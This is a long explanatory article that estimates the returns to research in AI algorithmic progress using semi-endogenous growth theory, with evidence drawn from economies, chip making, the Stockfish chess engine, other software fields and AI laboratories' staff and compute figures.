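A β of 3 would give an absurd result for AI. If the 700-fold gain in efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues measured since GPT-2 was steady, research input would have had to rise by a factor of 700 cubed, or about 340 million. That assumes a λ of 1, and a lower λ would make the figure larger. AI budgets have grown quickly, but by far less than that. With the β of 0.2 from chips, research input would have had to rise only 3.7-fold.

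Algorithmic efficiency, like the number of transistors on a chip, doubles often. That alone tends to produce a low β, so a low β for AI doesn't mean that ideas in AI are easy to find. The β for chips is no safer to apply to AI than the β for the economy, because there is no known conversion between transistors and algorithmic efficiency either.

A forecast for AI doesn't need a β from another field if AI is already on a balanced growth path, because the former growth of research input then reveals the drag. If research input stops growing, the doubling time changes as follows:

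new doubling time = old doubling time × (1 + λ × former growth rate of research input × years since it stopped)

If λ is 1 and research input had been doubling every year, the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency would lengthen each year by 69 per cent of its original value. The same is true of any power of algorithmic efficiency. For example, if the time horizon rose with the square of algorithmic efficiency, its β would be half as large, but its doubling time would lengthen by the same percentage.

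The studies of economies and industries are mainly useful as evidence about the sign of β. Proportional gains got harder to find in fields as different as corn breeding and chip manufacturing, so it would be surprising if AI were an exception. But these studies cannot show how much harder each doubling of algorithmic efficiency is than the last. Estimating that requires data on AI's own research input and progress, as well as an assumption about λ.

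### Whether research explains the growth

All these estimates of β assume that measured research caused the progress. Erdil and colleagues propose a minimum test of that assumption: the growth equation should fit the data significantly better with a measure of research input than with λ set to zero. They find that often no available measure passes.

This is partly because steady growth is consistent with very different explanations. Suppose A grows by 2 per cent a year while research grows by 6 per cent. Research may be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, in which case r is a third. Or A may be growing for reasons unrelated to measured research, in which case λ and β could both be zero. Both explanations fit the past equally well, but if research stopped growing, A's growth would gradually slow under the first and continue as before under the second.

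λ is very unlikely to be zero for a technology like chips, which engineers have to design. A failed test may only mean that research input never changed abruptly enough to have a visible effect. But a failed test still weakens the estimates of r, because dividing the growth of output by the growth of research gives a number whether or not the research caused the output growth. Erdil and colleagues call this method "naive" and regard it as suitable for rough estimates. AI data could have the same weakness if research input and algorithmic efficiency have both grown smoothly.

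The choice of input measure also affects the estimate of β. A narrow measure counts only people working directly on a technology, while a broad one includes everyone in related fields. In a new field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base. If the narrow count rises tenfold while the broad count doubles, and progress is steady, using the narrow count gives a β 3.3 times as high. For an AI laboratory, the narrow measure would be its own staff and experimental compute, and a broad measure would also include universities and competitors whose published ideas it uses.

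Productivity is also hard to use as a measure of ideas, because economists calculate it as the growth left over after accounting for other factors. If they attribute more growth to education, less productivity growth remains for research to explain.

Productivity also depends on how well an economy uses its ideas and resources. Jones points out that productivity fell for two decades in countries such as Italy and Spain, although their stock of ideas clearly did not shrink. He concludes that workers and capital must have ended up in less productive uses, which economists call misallocation. A slowdown in American productivity could likewise mean that firms had become worse at turning ideas into growth, even if researchers were finding as many ideas as before.

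Changes in misallocation can distort estimates of β in either direction. Jones estimates that American productivity grew by about 1.3 per cent a year after 1950 and attributes 0.3 points of that to falling misallocation, which leaves 1 per cent for new ideas. If research input grew by 3 per cent a year and λ is 1, using all 1.3 per cent gives a β of 2.3, while using only the growth from ideas gives a β of 3. Jones calls his misallocation figure, which comes from a study of declining discrimination against women and Black Americans, very uncertain. Another study, of American manufacturing, found that misallocation had worsened, although at least two thirds of that change may be measurement error.

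### The predicted slowdown in growth

Ha and Howitt objected in 2007 that semi-endogenous theory kept predicting a growth slowdown that did not happen. They favoured Schumpeterian growth theory, a rival in which firms grow by replacing one another's products with better ones. The versions that compete with semi-endogenous theory resemble Young's model, with a β of zero for each product.

Jones replies that other sources of growth have postponed the slowdown. He divides American growth in income per person since 1950, about 2 per cent a year, into five parts.

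| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Less misallocation | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

The education figure comes from the years people spent at school, which rose by slightly less than one per decade during the twentieth century. Each extra year raises a worker's output by roughly 5 to 7 per cent, so schooling added about half a percentage point to annual growth. The share of people in work rose from about 55 to 62 per cent, mainly because more women took jobs.

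Only population growth can continue indefinitely, because the other four sources all have limits. Jones's figures imply that once those four stop contributing, income per person will grow by 0.3 per cent a year and take about 230 years to double, compared with 35 years at the old rate. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, also attribute more than three quarters of growth since 1950 to rising education and research intensity.

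Some of these sources already seem to be running out. Since the 1990s, the share of young Americans who finish high school has stayed at about 85 per cent, and the share who finish university at roughly a third. Better education also cannot make up for slower growth in the number of researchers forever. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive, 20 years of education raise productivity by a fixed amount, and later generations with the same education are no more productive as a result.

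The share of people in research could keep rising for much longer. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers in a population of more than 7 billion. Jones suggests that their number could rise by a factor of three to seven as China, India and other countries develop. With an r of a third, that would eventually raise incomes by 44 to 91 per cent. If half the increase came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, enough to at least partly offset the slowdown for several generations.

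Jones's reply shows that semi-endogenous theory is compatible with decades of steady growth, but his calculation assumes the theory and doesn't test it. He has to work out both r and the growth in the share of people doing research from one number, the 1 per cent growth of ideas. He sets r to a third and finds that the share must have grown by 2 per cent a year. If he had set r to a half, the share would have had to grow by only 1 per cent a year, and the long-run growth rate would be 0.5 per cent instead of 0.3.

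Jones's reply is also weaker for productivity than for income. More education and employment account for 0.7 of the 2 percentage points of income growth, but he subtracts both before calculating productivity. To explain productivity growth, he has to rely mainly on the rising share of people in research. This share is part of research input, so the theory still predicts a slowdown if research input as a whole grew more slowly.

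How much growth in research input has slowed depends on which countries' researchers are counted. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth in the number of researchers slowed from 4.1 per cent a year before 2003 to 2.8 per cent afterwards. With China and Russia included, it slowed only from 3.2 to 3.0 per cent. Semi-endogenous growth theory therefore implies that long-run growth will be 32 per cent slower if only OECD research counts, but about 6 per cent slower if Chinese and Russian research counts equally. Jones doesn't know how much weight to give Chinese research, because some of it may have gone into catching up with existing technology.

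Even a large slowdown in research would take a long time to appear in national statistics. In the American figures, growth in the number of researchers fell from 3.4 to 2.1 per cent a year in 2003. If β is 3, λ is 1 and growth was balanced beforehand, the growth rate of ideas would fall from 1.13 per cent a year to 0.97 per cent after fifteen years, and eventually to 0.7 per cent. The fall of 0.16 percentage points over those fifteen years is tiny compared with the uncertainty range in Jones's comparison of growth before 1929 and after 1950, which included changes of more than 1.5 points in either direction. American productivity growth has slowed since around 2003, but the theory predicts too gradual a change for this to be strong evidence in its favour.

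AI could provide a quicker test, especially if research input stayed flat. The doubling time of algorithmic efficiency would then lengthen under Jones's theory, but stay constant under the Schumpeterian versions as long as laboratories did not spread the same research over more products.

The case studies favour Jones's theory but don't completely rule out the rival theory, since a chip manufacturer or a seed company may itself be spreading its researchers over a growing number of products.

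## Evidence from software

Programmers can measure progress in software the way AI researchers measure theirs, by how much less computation a program needs to reach the same result. This largely avoids a problem with evidence from economic productivity or chip density, which nobody knows how to convert into algorithmic efficiency.

Software research also resembles AI research in how the work is done. Someone changes a program, tests whether the change helps, and keeps it if it does. People can use the better version at once, whereas a new idea may take years to raise a country's gross domestic product (GDP), which also depends on schooling, employment and how well firms use their resources. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* therefore treats software as the nearest available stand-in for AI research. The article summarises the work of Erdil and colleagues,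 who estimated r, the returns to research, for five kinds of software. Of the five, only computer chess has a detailed record of both research and progress.

### Turning chess ratings into computation

Stockfish is a free chess program and one of the strongest in the world. Its developers track its strength in Elo points, a scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how well the stronger one will score. As with the ECI, differences in Elo are meaningful but ratios are not, so Elo ratings can't be used directly in Jones's equation.

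The developers have also measured how many points Stockfish gains when it gets more computation for each move. Erdil and colleagues use that relationship in reverse. If a new version is stronger on the same computer, they work out how much extra computation the old version would have needed to play as well:

efficiency gain = exp(rating gain ÷ 142.987)

A gain of 99 points counts as a doubling of efficiency, and a gain of 10 points as an improvement of 7 per cent.

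They measure research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a platform that spreads the testing of Stockfish over many computers. When a developer proposes a change, called a patch, Fishtest plays the changed program against the existing one. Each test therefore represents both an idea that somebody thought worth trying and the computation used to try it. This makes the number of tests more comparable to an AI laboratory's experiments than the number of developers would be.

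### Fitting the equation

In Jones's equation, A^β rises in proportion to the total of R^λ over time. Erdil and colleagues add random variation, so that the same amount of testing can produce more progress in one month than in another. They also allow for occasional large jumps, because Stockfish's efficiency leapt in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. They then use maximum likelihood estimation to find the values of λ, β and the size of the random variation that make the record of 255 efficiency measurements, which begins in 2013, most probable.

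The estimates of λ and β are 0.39 and 0.48, which give an r of about 0.83 (standard error 0.15, 90 per cent range roughly 0.58 to 1.07).

With these values, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31 per cent. Each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 28 per cent if the number of tests stays the same. To keep efficiency growing at a constant rate, the developers would have to run 2.3 times as many tests each time efficiency doubled.

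Chess data can separate λ from β because testing and efficiency did not rise in step. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at about 0.25 for the American economy, but research and productivity there rose so closely together that 66 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would.

Stockfish also passes their minimum test of whether research input matters. If λ were zero, an improvement in fit as large as the one they found would occur only about 0.4 per cent of the time. They then fitted the equation to the first 80 per cent of the data and used it to predict the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times as probable under the version that included testing as under the version without it. That is a modest advantage, and they had chosen the cut-off so that the 2020 jump fell in the data used for fitting.

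Neither result proves that more testing caused the progress, because developers may test more when Stockfish looks easy to improve. Economists usually address this problem by finding something that affects progress only through the amount of research, such as an unrelated change in funding. Erdil and colleagues could not find anything suitable for Stockfish, and they note that their estimate of testing's effect on progress could be too high or too low.

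### Dividing one growth rate by another

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research input. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year while testing grew by 23 per cent, so the ratio is 2.4. This is almost three times the r that Erdil and colleagues obtained by fitting the equation to the same data.

The ratio of efficiency growth to testing growth equals r on a balanced growth path, but Stockfish was not on one. If r is 0.83, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain only 19 per cent annual growth in efficiency. Stockfish improved much faster than that, partly because its developers had not yet used up the easier ideas and partly because of the jump in 2020.

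Such an imbalance can last a long time when λ is small. With Stockfish's parameter values, the adjustment has a half-life of 7.7 years. Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio becomes accurate when research input rises steadily and λ is large, because progress then responds quickly to changes in input.

The two estimates lead to very different forecasts. At 55 per cent a year, efficiency doubles about every 15 months. If the growth of testing halved, the doubling time would eventually reach two and a half years under the ratio of 2.4, but more than seven years under the fitted values. Under the fitted values, it would lengthen to 3.7 years even if testing kept growing at its old rate, so a slowdown in a field like this doesn't show that research input has slowed.

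The ratio can also underestimate r, as it does when an AI laboratory has recently begun to expand faster and its algorithmic efficiency has not had time to respond. Cunningham and colleagues use the ratio for AI, which is correct only if AI is on a balanced growth path.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate of efficiency over several years. The fields were computer vision (programs that interpret images), reinforcement learning (programs that learn by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once) and linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fixed number of lorries). In reinforcement learning, "sample efficiency" measures how little practice a program needs to reach a given standard.

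As a measure of research input, they counted the authors who had published papers on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of academic work.

| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Growth ratio | Median estimate of r | 90 per cent interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (sample efficiency), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
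| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it depends on an especially rough figure, a doubling time of two years. Erdil and colleagues got this figure by combining Moore's law with a study's finding that better algorithms helped SAT solvers at least as much as better hardware did.

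If AI systems do all the research and their research input rises in proportion to A, progress would speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. If research input instead depends on hiring and chip purchases, a field with an r of 1.1 responds to a slowdown in that input in much the same way as one with an r of 0.9.

### What a single growth rate can show

Many combinations of λ and β are consistent with a single growth rate, so Erdil and colleagues use Bayesian inference. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every combination before they look at the data. They then give more weight to combinations that make the observed growth rate likely and less to the others.

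The prior for r has a median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.03 to 37.5. For computer vision, updating on a single growth rate narrows the interval to between 0.82 and 2.42. The top of the interval was about 1,400 times the bottom before the update and about three times the bottom after it.

Much of that precision comes from another part of the prior, the assumed growth rate of efficiency at the start of the period. Erdil and colleagues centred this on r times the growth rate of the number of authors, which is the rate on a balanced growth path. They acknowledge that this choice strongly affects the results. It pulls the estimates towards the growth ratio, and for computer vision the two are almost identical.

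The intervals therefore don't fully allow for the error that occurred in chess. If computer vision was as far from balanced growth as Stockfish was, its r would be about 0.5, well below the bottom of its interval. A single growth rate is also not enough to test whether Jones's equation fits the field at all. Erdil and colleagues still prefer this method to the plain ratio because it gives some indication of the uncertainty, but they call the results tentative. Epoch AI gives most weight to chess.

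A single growth rate also leaves λ and β individually very uncertain. In computer vision, the 90 per cent interval for β runs from 0.22 to 4.05. If research input stopped growing, the doubling time would lengthen each year by less than two months if β were at the bottom of that range, and by almost three years if it were at the top.

### Newer estimates for language models

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to language models, again using publication records to measure research input. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the central estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models had the highest estimate, 1.9, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields both include 1.

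These figures have the same weakness as the earlier ones, because Ho and Whitfill also had only one average growth rate per field. Their λ averages 1.40 over the three fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider that unrealistic and hope that the data determine r better than they determine λ. The difference from Stockfish's λ of 0.39 matters for the timing of a slowdown. If research input grew at a continuous rate of 25 per cent a year, the adjustment would have a half-life of about two years with a λ of 1.40 and seven years with a λ of 0.39.

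The estimate of r for language models also depends on how fast their algorithmic efficiency has grown. Ho and Whitfill assume a threefold gain each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls that overly conservative, crediting the criticism to Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. A tenfold gain would roughly double the growth ratio, and so the estimate of r. The tenfold estimate includes gains that most earlier studies largely missed, which come from training after a model has learned to predict text.

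Other researchers have combined evidence of this kind with their own judgement. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a median r of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6), after adjusting for compute shortages and for AI systems getting smarter. *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI's effect on the economy, uses a default of 1.25, taken from Erdil and colleagues. These numbers draw on much of the same evidence, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

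### Tests, authors or spending

The number of tests is a good measure of the effort that goes directly into Stockfish, but it leaves out research done elsewhere. Neural networks, for example, came from decades of work that had nothing to do with Fishtest. The effort per test may also have changed. Detecting an improvement of one Elo point takes about four times as many games as detecting an improvement of two. If patches now bring smaller gains, each test may need more games, in which case research input has grown faster than the number of tests. The true r would then be lower than the estimate.

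Author counts cover a whole field, but they depend on where the field's boundary is drawn. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which link the layers of a neural network and which language models adopted from computer vision. Counting only language researchers leaves out the people who developed this technique, while including everyone in computer vision adds many who contributed nothing to language models. Ho and Whitfill suspect that broader measures of research input have grown more slowly, which would make r higher.

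The number of authors is also a poor measure of how much work goes into producing training data. Epoch AI argues that better data may account for most of the measured progress in language models. Companies spend billions of dollars on training data, and much of that work never leads to a published paper.

Spending is a convenient measure of an AI laboratory's research input because it covers staff, experiments and data in a single unit. But computation gets cheaper over time, so a laboratory with a flat budget could run more experiments every year, and its research input might keep growing. Spending doesn't work as a measure for Stockfish, because much of the work on this open-source program is unpaid.

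### How much progress came from cheaper hardware

Because computation has become cheaper, author counts also understate how fast research input grew in the past. Suppose the number of authors in a field grows by 50 per cent a year, the compute for their experiments grows by 150 per cent, and the two contribute equally to research input. Research input then grows by about 100 per cent a year, so an estimate of r based on authors alone is twice as high as it should be. The number of Stockfish tests is less affected because it rises when cheaper computation lets developers run more tests.

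Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because faster machines let programmers try more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower than the historical estimates if compute grows slowly or stays fixed.

Some innovations also save more computation at larger scales. Epoch AI describes a comparison between the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older network design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. Anyone measuring efficiency at the largest available scale would therefore have recorded a fourfold gain from using more training compute, even if researchers had no new ideas.

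If training compute stopped growing, gains from using existing ideas at a larger scale would stop at once, whereas growth in algorithmic efficiency slows only gradually in Jones's equation. The doubling time of measured efficiency could therefore jump as soon as compute levelled off, then lengthen gradually as new ideas became harder to find.

The size of that jump is uncertain because the comparison used small training runs, and the researchers had to extrapolate over five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of recent models. Epoch AI also points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

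### From a chess engine to a language model

The estimate of r for Stockfish depends on how many Elo points each doubling of computation adds. If a doubling added 82 points instead of 99, the same rise in rating would represent more doublings of efficiency, and r would be 1 instead of 0.83. Using a fixed number of points is a simplification, since extra computation may help a very strong program less than a weaker one.

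Stockfish's efficiency also concerns running a program, whereas algorithmic efficiency in AI concerns training one. The two can improve at different rates, and r may differ between them. Chess also has a single aim and a reliable test of success that takes little compute. A language model has to do many things, and researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea works at that scale. AI researchers also have more directions to explore, so they can switch to another when one becomes difficult.

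The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to AI research because its contestants train a language model. They all use the same eight-chip setup, so better hardware cannot explain the records. According to METR (2026), the Muon optimiser, a method for adjusting a model as it learns, began in the contest and is now widely used outside it.

METR found that the work that went into each 1 per cent of speed-up had stayed roughly constant since January 2025. Taken at face value, this would mean a β near zero. If β were the same as for Stockfish, the work needed for each 1 per cent would rise by 39 per cent every time the speed doubled, provided the amount of research going on stayed the same.

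The result surprised METR, and the evidence for it is weak. It comes from interviews with two contributors and from a language model's guesses at how long each contribution took, which METR calls very speculative. A 39 per cent increase could easily go unnoticed in such data. AI tools may also have saved contributors time as the remaining ideas got harder to find, in which case human hours alone would understate the growth of research input and make β look lower than it is. By April 2026, METR (2026) had listed four recent contributions credited to AI agents.

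## Evidence from AI laboratories' inputs and outputs

The NanoGPT speedrun involves only one small model. For the much larger models that AI companies release, researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This ratio equals r only on a balanced growth path, and for Stockfish it was almost three times too high. Researchers still use it because nobody outside the companies has the detailed records a better method would need. The companies don't publish either growth rate, so outsiders have to estimate both.

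### Efficiency as what compute cannot explain

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it using scaling laws, which describe how much a model improves when it gets more training compute but no new methods. They credit any further improvement to algorithms. If a company trains a new model with four times the compute of its last one, and the new model performs as well as the old design would have with 12 times the compute, the remaining factor of three counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists calculate total factor productivity.

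The remainder includes everything the compute figures leave out, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger BERT with 3 per cent of the training compute. Compute figures usually cover the small model alone, so distillation here looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But distillation only reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, and doesn't let a company with the largest training budget build a better one.

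Better training data also ends up in the remainder. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a more recent open model, with changes in training data over a similar period. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, open collections such as UltraFineWeb drew on the whole internet and used trained classifiers to pick out the most useful text. They found that better data accounted for most of the gains, but they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. If data improvements count as output, spending on data has to count as research input. Leaving it out makes the estimate of r too high if data spending grew faster than spending on staff and compute.

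### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

The most widely used estimate of algorithmic progress comes from the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Anson Ho and his colleagues fitted a formula to hundreds of published results from 2012 to 2023, relating a language model's performance to its size, training data and date. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Efficiency therefore rose 2.83-fold a year, which other researchers usually round to threefold. They concluded that growth in compute still contributed more to the progress of language models than better algorithms did.

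The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given time. But the laboratories with the most compute may also have the best algorithms, in which case the formula can attribute the effects of one to the other. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that progress might be up to nine times slower than estimated. Epoch AI now gives a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 64 for the threefold figure.

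In a December 2025 paper, the ECI's developers estimated a gain of about sixfold a year, with ranges for different model families spanning 2- to 50-fold. A simpler regression in the same paper gave 20-fold, and direct comparisons between models gave 2- to 400-fold.

Researchers can compare models directly by choosing a level of capability and measuring how fast the least training compute used to reach it falls over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this for many levels and takes a weighted average. It finds a fall of about 60-fold a year, which means that the compute needed to match a given model halves every two months.

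Direct comparisons often involve so few models that a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that reduction were repeated every month, compute efficiency would increase by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

Epoch AI reached its tenfold estimate by judging all of this evidence together, not by using a formula. The estimate allows for the training that teaches models to reason before they answer, which brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. That gain was a single step and may not recur every year. One of Epoch AI's own examples implies a slower gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on a broad test of knowledge.

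Other figures are close to the original threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of AI, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

All these estimates rely on models that companies and universities had already built. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues instead trained small models with and without the main innovations since 2012. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as a gain of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. A later revision of the paper puts the figure for the largest models at about 2.1-fold a year.

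### How fast research input has grown

Total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Not all of these people do research, and the companies don't say how many do.

AI laboratories use most of their research and development (R&D) compute for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its R&D compute for final training runs, and Chinese companies seem to have divided theirs similarly. No outsider has a year-by-year record of experimental compute, so Cunningham and colleagues use the growth of the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, as a proxy.

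To combine staff and compute into one growth rate, they weight each by its share of research spending:

g_R = (staff share × growth rate of staff) + (compute share × growth rate of compute)

In theory, a company trying to get the most research for its money will shift spending between staff and chips until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research either way. If chips then take two thirds of the budget, 1 per cent more chips raises research input by about two thirds of 1 per cent. If companies misjudge the balance, the budget shares reflect only what managers believe staff and chips are worth.

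A 2024 estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training leading models. With that share and 3.3-fold annual growth in compute, research input grows 2.8-fold a year if staff doubles and 3.2-fold if it triples. Growth in research input can also be estimated by subtracting price growth from the growth of total research spending, but no existing price index suits a budget in which compute gets rapidly cheaper and wages do not.

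Neither calculation includes the compute that runs AI systems as researchers, because no laboratory has published how much it uses for this. The amount was probably small until coding agents became common. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to its own coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

### An r of about 1

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input both triple every year:

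r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

They need this number for a larger calculation about AI systems that improve AI, which they describe as a very rough calculation. The next table keeps the threefold growth in research input and changes only the estimate of algorithmic progress. Since β equals λ/r, the last column also gives the maximum β if λ is at most 1.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the estimate | Doubling time | r | Highest β |
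|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 20.5 months | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 9.1 months | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | Ho | 7.6 months | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | ECI researchers | 4.6 months | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 3.6 months | 2.1 | 0.5 |

If r is near 1, β is at most about 1, provided λ is at most 1. That assumption is reasonable if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The growth rates set no lower limit on β. With the λ of 0.39 from Stockfish, for example, an r of 1 would make β 0.39.

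If λ is 1, a year of flat research input would raise the doubling time from 7.6 months to about 16 on the threefold estimate, and from 3.6 months to 7.6 on the tenfold estimate. Both doubling times would become 2.1 times as long, because the proportional change depends only on λ and the former growth of research input. The disagreement about algorithmic progress therefore greatly affects r, but not how sharply progress would slow relative to its old pace.

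### The figures for OpenAI

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made a similar calculation for a single company. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year (a continuous rate of about 1.3), and its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year (a continuous rate of about 0.85).

To weight the two, they used OpenAI's budget for 2024, in which salaries cost $700 million and research compute $1 billion. This gives compute a share of 59 per cent. When they counted only research staff, added pay in shares and used a broader definition of research spending, the share rose to about 75 per cent. They took the average, 67 per cent, and assumed that algorithmic efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1, or threefold a year:

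g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.152

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.152 ≈ 0.95

The weight given to compute hardly affects r, which is 0.99 with a compute share of 59 per cent and 0.93 with 75 per cent. Measuring research input by spending may matter more, because chips get cheaper. If each dollar bought 40 per cent more computation every year, research input would have grown faster than these figures show, and r would be about 0.8.

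Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give computing a weight of only 0.20, based on the share of income that American research organisations do not pay to employees. The low weight helps them explain why AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years while computing resources doubled every two years. An average for research organisations is a poor guide to a company that spends more on chips than on people. Even so low a weight, however, would raise OpenAI's r only to 1.17.

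The weight on compute matters much more if one input slows and the other doesn't. If OpenAI's compute stopped growing while its staff kept growing at the old rate, then with a compute weight of 0.67, the growth rate of research input would fall by three quarters, and algorithmic efficiency would eventually take about four times as long to double. With a weight of 0.20, it would take only about 40 per cent longer.

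Both results assume that more staff can partly make up for a lack of compute. Ho and Whitfill cite a study in which Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to test this. When Whitfill and Wu ignored the need for experiments near the scale of the largest models, staff and compute appeared to be substitutes, but when they took it into account, staff and compute appeared to be strong complements. If they are strong complements, research input would eventually stop growing once compute did, however many people the company hired.

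An r of 0.95 is half the 1.9 that Ho and Whitfill obtained for language models when they measured research input by published papers. Company staff and compute have grown faster than the research literature, so the same progress implies a lower r. The right figure may lie in between, because OpenAI also uses ideas from academics. But counting these ideas may overstate their contribution, since academics can rarely test them at the scale of the largest models.

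### Short records and secret data

The growth rates in these calculations come from different periods. The threefold gain in efficiency is an average for 2012 to 2023, while the figures for staff and chips mostly describe the years since 2022. If research input grew more slowly before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a calculation that used the earlier period for both efficiency and input would give a higher r.

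OpenAI's record since then is also very short. Even if research input triples every year, half of any adjustment to a new growth rate takes 19 months with Stockfish's λ, so more than a quarter of the adjustment would remain after three years. AI may not have had time to reach a balanced growth path since its budgets began rising rapidly.

Cunningham and colleagues defend the assumption of balanced growth by arguing that algorithmic progress has been smooth and steady. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for a constant rate quite weak and suggest that reasoning models may have accelerated progress. Under Jones's equation, if research input and efficiency both triple in a year but g, the growth rate of efficiency, is doubling every four years, then β is 0.84 with λ equal to 1, and r is 1.19 instead of 1. With Stockfish's λ, the same acceleration would raise r to about 1.7. A slowdown in algorithmic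 progress would lower r.

The recent surge in AI systems doing research makes the calculation even harder. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research input now grows much faster than threefold a year, and there has been little time for this growth to affect algorithmic efficiency.

The companies have better data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of new models, which outsiders have known only very roughly since 2024, and a breakdown of their research spending into staff, experiments and AI systems. They also suggest a much easier step, which is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but they would help to show whether staff can substitute for compute.

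### Progress that depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of some algorithms depends heavily on a laboratory's training compute. They started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most changes had small effects. A newer activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input, made training 1.17 times as efficient, and newer learning-rate schedules improved efficiency by less than 5 per cent.

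The individual gains also multiply to more than the total gain. Multiplying the results for four components gives a predicted 3.43-fold loss of efficiency from reverting all of them, but reverting them together made the model only 1.33 times less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that older components work better with one another than with modern ones.

In small training runs, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network. Including published estimates for improvements that those runs did not test, such as better data, raises the total gain to about 76-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

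The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, however. The comparison that Epoch AI describes implies that every tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage about 2.6 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their own measurements to the largest training runs of 2023 and arrive at a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at the largest scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformers | 352-fold |
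| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the total comes from the first two changes, whose benefits grow with compute, so the rate of progress depends on which older design a researcher uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63 per cent a year, but relative to a standard Transformer it stays constant at a factor of two.

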